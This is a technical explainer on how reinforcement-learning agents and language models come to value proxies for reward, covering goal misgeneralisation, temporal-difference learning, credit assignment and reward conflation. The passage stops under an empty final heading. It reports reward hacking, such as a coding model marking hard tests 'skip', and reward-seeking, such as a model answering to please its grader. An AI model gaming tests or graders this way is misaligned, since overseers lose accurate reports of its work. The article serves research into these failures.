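# How learning agents come to value proxies for reward

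## What it means for a learner to value a proxy

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a training process scores the outcome with a number, and a learning rule adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and large language models. A known fault of the method is that an agent can come to pursue something that merely accompanied the high scores, and keep pursuing it even where doing so doesn't raise its score.

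*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows the fault in a simple maze game. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which took one key, but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them had no chest to open.

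### Reward, value and proxy

The *reward* is the number that the training process gives: here, something positive when a chest opens and zero otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *value* of a state is the return that an agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, $v(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Agents have to estimate value from experience, and the estimate can be wrong.

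Picking up a key shows the difference between reward and value. The reward at that step is zero, but the value jumps because, in the training mazes, having a key usually meant opening a chest soon afterwards. Valuing keys this way is correct in those mazes but leads to mistakes when the mazes change. In a maze with three chests, a fourth key adds nothing to the expected return, but the agent collects it anyway.

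A *proxy* is a signal, state, action or rule that accompanied reward in training but wasn't what the reward was for. Proxies gain value through *credit assignment*, the process by which a learning rule selects which earlier states, signals or actions to strengthen after a reward. The rule works from what came before the reward and has no separate access to the designer's purpose. Which proxies gain value therefore depends largely on *salience*, or how readily a given learner picks up a feature. For example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that a target's shape generally guided their maze-running agents more strongly than its colour.

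Philosophers and economists have an older pair of terms for similar ideas: a *terminal goal* is an end in itself, and an *instrumental goal* is a means to another end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that cannot tell the difference will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

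The assistant's error is the *conflation of reward and value*: scoring a state as good in itself because it usually leads to something good. In the formal version, a scoring rule $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the best achievable value $V_*$ if, after rescaling and shifting,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. At $\beta = 1$ the rule scores every state purely by what it leads to. Conflation of this sort sits in the reward, before any agent has learned anything. In the key-gathering case the reward was right, and the confusion of means with end arose in the agent.

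### Means, by-products and companions

A proxy's original correlation with reward has a cause, and that cause affects how the proxy will later fail. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses two imaginary cleaning robots to distinguish the possible causes. The paper is about trained models that themselves search for good actions, but the distinction also applies to simpler learners.

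One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping causes clean floors, so the proxy is a *means* to the reward, as keys are to chests. This robot will scatter the dust again afterwards if it can, because then there is more dusty floor to sweep. The other robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor causes this proxy, so it is a *by-product* of getting the reward. This robot cleans well until it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

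In the general case, the proxy is a *companion* of the reward, meaning that a common cause raises both. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. Running right brought the agent to both the wall and the coin, but reaching one did not cause it to reach the other.

Hubinger and colleagues call the sweeping case *side-effect alignment* because the reward arrives as a side effect of pursuing the proxy. They call the vacuum-bag case *instrumental alignment* because the robot cleans the floor as a means of getting dust. Keys are an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, and Langosco and colleagues list them as one, but in Hubinger and colleagues' terms an agent that maximises keys is side-effect aligned.

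An agent's behaviour can show that it values a means for its own sake when more of the means is available than the end can use, or when the agent can undo the end and start over. It can show that the agent values a by-product when an easier source of the by-product becomes available. For a companion, moving the coin is enough. In some training settings, however, behaviour doesn't reveal which thing the agent values. Suppose a button always lights a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else lights it, and the reward is for the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight behave identically. The delay does contain the information that the lamp earns the reward, but, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, training selects on behaviour, so it can't favour one agent over the other.

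### Objects, places, rules, styles and judges

A proxy can be a location as well as an object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agent learned to go to the corner, and it kept going there after they moved the cheese.

A rule of action can also serve as a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the agent was paired instead with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot despite repeated penalties, even though its past reward was among its inputs. The paper reports a similar rule in Gopher, a language model, after a prompt with ten worked algebra examples. Each example had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to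 ask the user for their values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" This case involved only examples and no reward, so the pattern also occurs outside reinforcement learning.

In language models, the proxy may be a style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surge of goblin and gremlin metaphors in the company's chat models to training for a playful "Nerdy" personality. The proxy may also be a judge's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after also receiving a stray block of data indicating that its *grader* (the program that scores answers) rewarded even numbers.

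### Three readings of "in its own right"

Saying that an agent values keys in their own right means, at a minimum, that it keeps pursuing them when they no longer bring reward. The phrase can also mean something stronger, but evidence for this minimal claim does not by itself support a stronger one.

The minimal claim that a learner values a proxy is a claim about its *persistent behaviour*. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing that task well, even if it doesn't represent the goal. Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of a course of action under a mixture of goal-pursuing agents, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, with its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue no goal, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. If the first is larger on average and reward in the new setting is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal.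 This calculation is feasible in a small grid world but quickly becomes intractable elsewhere. Brown and Young use a more practical test, in which they put two objects in a maze, run 100 episodes, and count how often the agent reaches each one first.

Behaviour alone is too weak a standard, because by that standard, as Hubinger and colleagues remark, even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The definitions therefore also require competence. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which doesn't show that it had come to value that place.

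On another reading, "values" refers to a *stored estimate*. Many agents consist of an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which learns to estimate value and so guides the actor's training. In the coin game, the critic assigned high value to the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Such an estimate is based on past rewards and is out of date, so enough experience of the proxy failing ought to correct it. The agent's behaviour also need not match the estimate. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, away from the states its own critic rated highest.

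On the most demanding reading, the proxy has become a *represented end*, meaning that the system represents it as a goal and chooses actions by working out what would bring it about. Hubinger and colleagues call such a goal a mesa-objective and reserve the term for systems that run an explicit search. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the broader term "internally-represented goals", which includes learned representations that do a similar job implicitly. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and the key-gathering agent is not evidence of it.

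The contrast between terminal and instrumental goals fully applies only to systems that represent their ends, since a system without plans has no means and ends to tell apart. Even when a system does represent its ends, it may be unclear which kind of goal it has. A model that works for its grader's approval might treat approval as the end or as a way to avoid modification, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both.

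### Which test bears on which reading

Persistent behaviour is the easiest to test for. The test requires a *proxy-distinguishing situation*, in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses such situations in its version of the keys game. The distinguishing levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting more than it needs. Agents that failed on these levels performed capably on levels where both goals call for the same behaviour, so ordinary performance testing can miss a proxy. Failure on a distinguishing level establishes that the behaviour occurs but does not identify its cause.

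Withdrawing the reward while learning continues is the relevant test for the stored estimate. If the agent repeatedly meets the proxy without reward, the estimate should fall, and the behaviour should decline with it. Animal researchers use a variant, *contingency degradation*, in which food arrives whether or not the animal presses its lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how pressing then declines. Shah and colleagues describe a comparable case, a tree-chopping agent that learned without interruption. It became so good at chopping that it cut down all the trees in most copies of its world. After a long period of almost no reward, it eventually learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce.

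A value that doesn't fade is harder to interpret. Brown and Young trained agents on one target and then on another, and values learned in the first stage persisted through the second. But the old target was usually absent from the second stage, so preferring it never lowered the agent's reward, and an estimate is unlikely to change if no experience contradicts it. Values also cannot fade in a model that has stopped learning. Fading doesn't rule out a represented end either, since training can presumably rewrite those too.

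The remaining test, which psychologists call *outcome devaluation*, makes the reward worthless to see whether the learner represents what the proxy leads to. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and either pairs the food with a toxin or lets the animal eat its fill. When the lever returns, pressing it delivers no food, so the animal cannot learn the new value of pressing during the test. An animal that keeps pressing anyway is not acting on the current value of the food, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* counts its pressing as habit. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, so the lever was still a means to the reward for them.

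An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value may be acting from an outdated habit, or it may have come to value the lever as an end. Signals linked only indirectly to the food raise the same difficulty. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which animals learned that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the cue. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* interprets the loss of response to a signal paired directly with food as a sign that the response depended on some representation of the food. The response to the tone evidently did not, but this does not show that the tone was a goal from which the animals reasoned. Stronger evidence would be new plans for reaching the tone, or evidence from inside the learner.

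A language model has no appetite to sate, so the closest equivalent is to change what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues do this by training copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards. If the copies' behaviour follows those beliefs, the model represents the grader, which counting surplus keys could not have shown.

### Four labels for the failure

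*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in 25-step games full of monsters, where picking up shields gave protection but no reward. In 200-step games, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

*Reward misspecification* means that the training reward itself scores the wrong thing. For example, in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores well under misspecification and badly under goal misgeneralisation.

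*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model marks every difficult test "skip". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as doing well on a proxy reward and poorly on the true one. *Reward-seeking* is choosing actions based on what the model believes its grader rewards, as in the case of the even number.

One behaviour can fit several of these labels because they variously describe a flaw in the reward, a score, behaviour in new settings, and a motive. If the reward in the skipped-tests example counts a skipped test as a success, the reward is misspecified and the skipping is a hack. Whether the skipping is also reward-seeking depends on how the model came to do it. Højmark and colleagues note that a narrow habit would be enough to produce it, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeker may also behave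 well without hacking.

The goblin habit involved both misspecification and misgeneralisation. The reward was wrong within the Nerdy personality, and the habit then spread to conversations where that reward had never applied. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows for such combinations, and it suggests that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The model that answered 4 could also be a case of goal misgeneralisation. If its training reward had always favoured what users asked for, then the grader's approval was a proxy like the keys, and the stray block of data corresponded to the maze with too few chests.

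## How learning rules pass value from reward to earlier steps and accompanying signals

In the keys game, the agent learned to collect keys even though picking one up never earned a reward. The learning rule was working normally. In a long task, the reward often comes only at the end, and an agent that credited just the final step would never learn the earlier ones. Learning rules therefore have to pass some of the credit back to those earlier steps.

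### Passing value back through time

An agent could learn the value of each state by waiting until the end of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and comparing its estimates with the return it got. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to a driver who expected to be home in 30 minutes and is still in a traffic jam after 25. The driver can raise the estimate at once, without first getting home. In the same way, the agent corrects an estimate after every step:

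$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has just left, and $V(s)$ is its current estimate of that state's value. On the way to the next state, $s'$, the agent received the reward $r$. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the value of $s'$ because $s'$ comes one step later. The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a new estimate of the value of $s$ that includes one step of actual experience. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, called the *temporal-difference error* and written $\delta$. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update.

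Because $V(s')$ is also an estimate, the agent learns "a guess from a guess", as Sutton and Barto put it. The estimates still converge on the true values if the policy stays fixed, the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

Consider a chain of three states. The agent starts without a key, then holds a key, then stands at an open door. Going through the door ends the episode and earns a reward of 1. No other step earns a reward. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, with every estimate starting at 0.

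In the first episode, the first two steps change no estimates, because the reward and the next state's value are both 0. The last step has an error of 1, which raises the door's estimate to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from key to door leads to a state worth 0.5, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the key's estimate rises to 0.225. The state without a key gains value only in the third episode.

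| Episodes completed | No key | Key held | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the limit, each value is 0.9 times the next one, and all the errors are zero.

### The key as a source of reinforcement

In the third episode, picking up the key produces an error of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.2, two steps before the reward arrives. This error disappears by the end of training because the starting state's value already takes the key into account. But if the trained agent finds a key in an unfamiliar room, whose value is still 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, even though the agent has received no reward.

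In an agent with an actor and a critic, this error also trains the actor. The action that picked up the key becomes more likely, just as if the agent had received a reward of 0.81. Sutton and Barto call the term $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$ *conditioned reinforcement*, after experiments in which a signal for food comes to reinforce an animal's behaviour.

Suppose someone removes the door, and the agent can't tell until it has carried the key to where the door used to be. The episode ends there without a reward. If the agent has stopped learning, the key's value stays at 0.9 and the agent keeps collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues tested their key-gathering agent without training it on the new mazes, so its estimates could not change.

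If the agent is still learning, the first wasted trip has an error of −0.9 and halves the key's value to 0.45. The next two trips reduce it to 0.225 and then 0.113. The starting state's value stays at 0.81 after the first wasted trip, because the key still had its old value when the agent picked it up, and then falls to 0.61 and 0.41. The key can still reinforce other behaviour while its value is falling. After one wasted trip, finding a key in an unfamiliar room has an error of 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.4.

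A proxy that is losing its value can pass some of it to a new proxy. In a simulation, Sutton and Barto repeatedly presented a new cue just before one that had already acquired value, and gave no reward. The new cue's value rose, then declined as the old cue lost its own.

The agent has to experience the failure to make this correction. Sutton and Barto contrast *model-free* agents, which rely on stored values or a stored policy, with *model-based* agents, which plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. In their example, a rat knows a maze whose best goal box holds a reward of 4. Someone puts the rat directly into that box, where it finds that the reward is now 1. A model-based rat can switch at once to a box worth 3, but a model-free rat has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before its values at the earlier turns change.

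### Sharing value among features

The missing-door example treated holding a key as the same state whether or not there was a door. If an agent kept a table with a separate entry for every state and could see that the door was gone, the new state would start with a value of 0. But most tasks have far too many states for a table. Agents instead compute value from features of the state, so the value learned for a feature also applies in states the agent has never seen.

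The simplest such agent adds up one weight for each feature present:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(s), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\, \delta\, x_i(s)$$

where $x_i(s)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. All the features present share a single error, $\delta$. If the total prediction was too low, all their weights go up, and if it was right, none of them changes.

With $\gamma$ set to 0, the agent predicts only the immediate reward, and $\delta$ is the reward minus the sum of the weights present. Sutton and Barto show that the update then has the same form as the *Rescorla–Wagner rule*, which two psychologists, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, published in 1972 as a model of how animals learn which signals predict an event such as food. For each cue present,

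$$\Delta w_i = \alpha_i\, \beta\, \Big(R - \sum_j w_j\Big)$$

where $R$ is the most value that the reward can support and $\beta$ depends on the kind of reward. The factor $\alpha_i$ is the salience of the cue. Sutton and Barto, in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, trace the rule to Widrow and Hoff, who had first described it as a procedure for training neural networks.

Suppose two cues always appear together, followed by a reward of 1, and each has a step size ($\alpha_i\beta$) of 0.1. On the first trial the error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.1. The prediction is now 0.2, so the next error is 0.8 and each weight rises by another 0.08. Learning stops when the weights add up to 1, and since the cues gain equally on every trial, each ends at 0.5.

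If the step sizes are 0.3 and 0.1, the more salient cue gains three times as much weight as the other on every trial. The weights are 0.3 and 0.1 after one trial and 0.48 and 0.16 after two, and they approach 0.75 and 0.25. When a salient cue reduces how much value a weaker one gains, psychologists call it *overshadowing*. *Rescorla-Wagner rule* (Braun, 2020) lists it among the findings that the rule explains.

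This calculation does not depend on which cue the designer intended to reward. In the coin game, the coin and the end wall appeared together. If the wall were three times as salient to a learner of this kind, the wall would get 0.75 and the coin 0.25. Further training would not change the split, because the prediction error would already be zero.

The order of learning can matter even more than salience. Suppose one cue has reached a weight of 1 before a second cue joins it. The prediction is right from the first joint trial, so the second cue gains nothing. If the first cue had reached only 0.95, the second would gain 0.025 at equal salience. This effect is called *blocking*, and Rescorla and Wagner designed their model mainly to account for it. By the same logic, a proxy learned early in training can prevent an agent from learning about the real source of the reward.

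Blocking doesn't stop a proxy from gaining value if it appears before the cue that already predicts the reward. Suppose the open door is already worth 1 and a key then starts to appear one step before it. The prediction error at the step from key to door is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the key gains value even though the door already predicts the reward perfectly. In Sutton and Barto's simulations, the earlier cue gained value and the later, previously trained cue lost some. Experiments with rabbits later confirmed this prediction.

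The exact numbers apply only to agents that add up fixed features. A deep neural network learns its own features, so how much value a cue gains also depends on the rest of the network. But when a network learns to predict value in the usual way, each weight still changes in proportion to the shared error. Once the predictions are accurate in every training situation, this error does not push value from a proxy to the goal.

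### Credit in policy gradients

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly and can do without value estimates. The basic version, REINFORCE, waits for the end of the episode and then makes one update for each action $A$ that the agent took in a state $S$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla \ln \pi(A \mid S, \theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\pi(A \mid S, \theta)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $A$ in state $S$. The gradient, $\nabla \ln \pi$, is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely in that state. $G$ is the return from that step onward. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, $G$ is the same for every action in the episode. After a successful episode, the rule strengthens all of them, including actions that made no difference and mistakes from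 which the agent recovered.

Developers train language models in much the same way. The model's answer is the episode, and each *token*, a word or piece of a word, is an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single reward for a long answer doesn't show which tokens were responsible for the result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that in GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt, every token in an answer gets the same score. A stock phrase in a correct proof therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step.

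Over many episodes, most of this undeserved credit cancels out. Suppose a model starts half its answers to a question with a stock phrase, and half its answers are correct whether or not they include the phrase. Correct answers get a score $G$ of 11 and wrong ones get 10. Let $X$ be 1 when the phrase appears and 0 when it doesn't, and let $p = 0.5$ be the probability that it appears. In a standard parameterisation, each answer changes the model's preference for the phrase by an amount proportional to $G(X - p)$. An answer with the phrase raises the preference by 5 or 5.5 units, and an answer without it lowers it by the same amounts. The changes average out to zero, but they are large, so chance can move the preference a long way.

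The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, such as the average score, from the return. With a baseline of 10.5, each change is only 0.25 units up or down, about a twentieth of what it was. The average change stays the same, because $X - p$ averages zero and the baseline drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[(G - b)(X - p)] = \mathrm{Cov}(G, X)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance, which measures how much the phrase and the score rise and fall together. It is zero if the phrase accompanies high scores only by chance.

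Now suppose the model tends to check its arithmetic after using the phrase, so that the phrase appears in 60% of correct answers to the question and 40% of wrong ones. The covariance is 0.05. The grader doesn't score the phrase, and the model could check its arithmetic without it, but each answer strengthens the phrase by 0.05 units on average. If $p$ stayed fixed, these gains would add up to about 5 units after 100 answers and 500 after 10,000. The random changes would typically add up to only about 2.5 and 25 units, because they grow with the square root of the number of answers. A baseline reduces the random changes but doesn't change the average gain.

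The same applies when the grader itself rewards the accompanying signal, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. By contrast, a phrase that the model merely uses more often on easy questions gets no lasting boost, because the formula compares answers to the same question, where the phrase makes no difference to the score.

The cancelling also depends on the model continuing to try answers both with and without the phrase. If early luck makes the phrase nearly certain, answers without it become too rare to correct the mistake. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes this as a vicious circle in which a policy makes its most frequent actions even more frequent.

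Better credit assignment can reduce the problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, including methods that assign credit to individual tokens. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) presents a method that traces the flow of information through the model to find the tokens that contribute most to the final answer, then gives them more credit. Such methods may keep a stock phrase from getting credit for a proof it appears in.

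Even if a learning rule credits actions perfectly, the agent could link those actions to different features of the situation. In the coin game, running right earned the reward, but the agent could have learned to run right because the coin was there, because the wall was there, or in every situation.

### How a baseline can expose a false cue

Suau studied a case in which the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading correlation. The agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the other end. It earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the door with the key. It observes its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it almost always has the key by the time it gets close to the door. An agent that moves at random has the key in 83% of its visits to the last position before the door, and one that picks the best action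 90% of the time has it in 99.9%. The rule "near the door, go right" therefore works well in training, but an agent that starts beside the door without the key will follow it and get nothing.

A baseline that depends only on location helps the agent notice the key. Going right with the key always has a return of 1, but the return minus the baseline is 0.305 when the agent moves at random and 0.006 when it picks the best action 90% of the time. Without the key, the corresponding values are −0.695 and −0.994. As the agent improves, the common case of having the key therefore has less influence on learning, and the rare, informative case of lacking it has more. This matters because the agent learns from small batches, which may contain only the common case. With unlimited data, the baseline would not change the average update.

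In three small grid worlds, Suau's agents did well on unfamiliar routes when they trained with the baseline and poorly when they trained on raw returns. Larger batches also helped the agents without a baseline in two of the three worlds. The baseline stopped helping when Suau rescaled the scores in each batch to a standard size. Most implementations of PPO, the policy-gradient method that Langosco and colleagues used for the coin and key agents, do this rescaling. The three worlds were designed to show the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

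### When the rewards cannot decide

A baseline can amplify the effect of a rare disagreement between proxy and goal only if the agent encounters one. If Suau's agent never reached the door without the key, it would get the same rewards whether its actions depended on the key or only on its own location.

The two cues show the problem in its simplest form. If they always appear together before a reward of 1, the predictions are perfect whenever

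$$w_{\text{proxy}} + w_{\text{goal}} = 1$$

Weights of 0 and 1 satisfy this equation, as do 1 and 0, or 0.75 and 0.25. More data of the same kind won't rule any of them out. The rewards determine only the sum of the weights, so the split depends on how salient each cue is to the learner, the weights it starts with and the order in which it encounters the cues.

This is the *identification problem*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines it for whole policies. A training level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

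$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{\text{goal}}(\pi)$$

A non-distinguishing level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. Because the definition concerns behaviour, a level can be non-distinguishing even if the proxy and the goal are in different places. Suppose an agent's goal is the cheese in a maze and its proxy is the corner. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, an agent heading for the corner collects the cheese on the way. Moving the cheese out of the corner is therefore a useful test only if it changes what the agent ought to do.

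Occasional disagreement between the proxy and the goal helps, but a simple learner can be slow to benefit from it. Suppose the proxy has a weight of 0.75 and the goal 0.25, and the proxy appears once by itself, without a reward. With a step size of 0.3, the proxy's weight falls to 0.525. When the two cues next appear together, the prediction is too low, and the more salient proxy regains three quarters of what it lost, ending at about 0.69. At this rate, halving the proxy's weight takes about nine disagreements, or 900 trials if they happen once in a hundred. By comparison, the two cues together reach more than half of the reward's value in two trials.

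If the proxy and the reward disagree on few enough training levels, an agent can pursue the proxy everywhere and still earn an almost perfect average return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a version of this. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction $q$ of the training levels are distinguishing (the proxy and the reward disagree on them), and that training stops once the agent's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $q$. If $q$ is no greater than $\varepsilon$, this agent meets the stopping condition, and it can then do badly in a setting where most levels are distinguishing. The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent.

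The paper also proves that a different objective rules out this failure. Training minimises the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible return on any level, instead of maximising the average return. An agent that ignores the goal does worst on distinguishing levels, so an adversary would select those levels for it. This works only if such levels are available before deployment and the reward is correct in them.

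Another approach is to tell the learner which features matter. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a control task with four features that affect the outcome and eight that only correlate with the right action during training. Its modified agent sees only the first four, so it can't rely on the others. This requires someone to know in advance which features affect the outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) instead redistributes rewards according to what caused them, separating an agent's skill from luck. The method is designed to keep the same policy optimal, so it presumably can't rule out a proxy-following policy that was already optimal in training.

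An observer who tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour faces a similar difficulty. Langosco and colleagues explain that some harmless ambiguity always remains because, for example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ambiguity is harmful when two possible goals call for different behaviour in situations that haven't come up yet.

When the training rewards don't determine which proxy an agent learns, the outcome depends on its *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the goal, and they suggest that frequent feedback is one reason their agent learned to collect keys. Their coin game gives more direct evidence that biases matter. The agent's actor and critic trained on the same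 levels with the same rewards but learned different proxies, and the researchers conclude that the two had different biases.

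## What follows when a step towards a goal is rewarded as if it were the goal

The agents that learned to collect keys had a correct reward, so further experience could have corrected their error. If a designer instead rewards the agent for each key, the error is in the reward itself, and experience can't correct it because the agent has nothing else to check the reward against.

Rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal conflates reward with value. The resulting proxy reward mixes the true reward, with weight $1-\beta$, and the best achievable value $V_*$, with weight $\beta$. Marklund and colleagues call $\beta$ the degree of conflation. Not every faulty reward has this form (OpenAI's goblins were not a means to anything), but designers often reward useful steps on purpose to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which the result is far worse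 than an agent that does the task the way its designers would have done it.

### A three-state example

At each step, the agent is in one of three states and chooses either to move or to stay.

| State | True reward | Result of moving | Result of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Intermediate with probability $\varepsilon$, otherwise common | Common |
| Intermediate | −1 | Goal | Intermediate |
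| Goal | $M$ | Common | Common |

Success is measured by the average reward per step over an unlimited run. Let $M$ be 20 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. A full cycle therefore averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.186 per step, the best possible average. An agent that reaches the intermediate state and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

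Now suppose the designer changes only the intermediate state's reward, setting it to 1. The full cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.206 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, almost five times as much. An agent that maximises this proxy reward will stay there forever, earning −1 per step on the true reward. Any proxy reward above 0.198 for the intermediate state, about a hundredth of the reward for the goal, has the same effect.

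### How much conflation is enough

In this setting, the value of a state is the extra reward an agent can expect to collect by starting there, compared with earning the best long-run average of 0.186 at every step. With the common state's value set to 0, the goal is worth 20 − 0.186, or about 19.8, because an agent there collects 20 and returns to the common state in one step. The intermediate state has a reward of −1 and leads to the goal in one step, so it is worth 19.8 − 1 − 0.186, or about 18.6. It is worth almost as much as the goal even though its own reward is negative.

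Mixing these values into the reward gives the following results.

| $\beta$ | Proxy reward in the intermediate state | Proxy average for the full cycle | Proxy average for staying | True average of the agent that maximises the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.196 | −0.02 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.205 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 0.377 | 18.6 | −1 |

The agent's behaviour switches abruptly from the best possible to the worst possible as $\beta$ rises above about 0.061.

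When $M$ is large and $\varepsilon$ is small, this threshold is roughly $1/M + \varepsilon$. Raising $M$ from 20 to 200 lowers it to about 0.015. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, an agent maximising the proxy will earn −1 on the true reward if $M is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Their proof assumes that $M$ exceeds $9/\beta^2$ and that $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta/3$. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since for $\beta = 0.1$ they require an $M$ above 900, but the table shows the failure at 20.

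Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the environment. First, the agent can't often visit some states with a high reward. Second, it can often visit other states that have a high value but a reward well below average. The agent can spend at most one step in 102 at the goal, but nearly every step at the intermediate state. Without the first property, slight conflation does no harm. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a cycle takes only four steps, and the agent keeps pursuing the goal until $\beta$ reaches about 0.63.

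### From the example to real tasks

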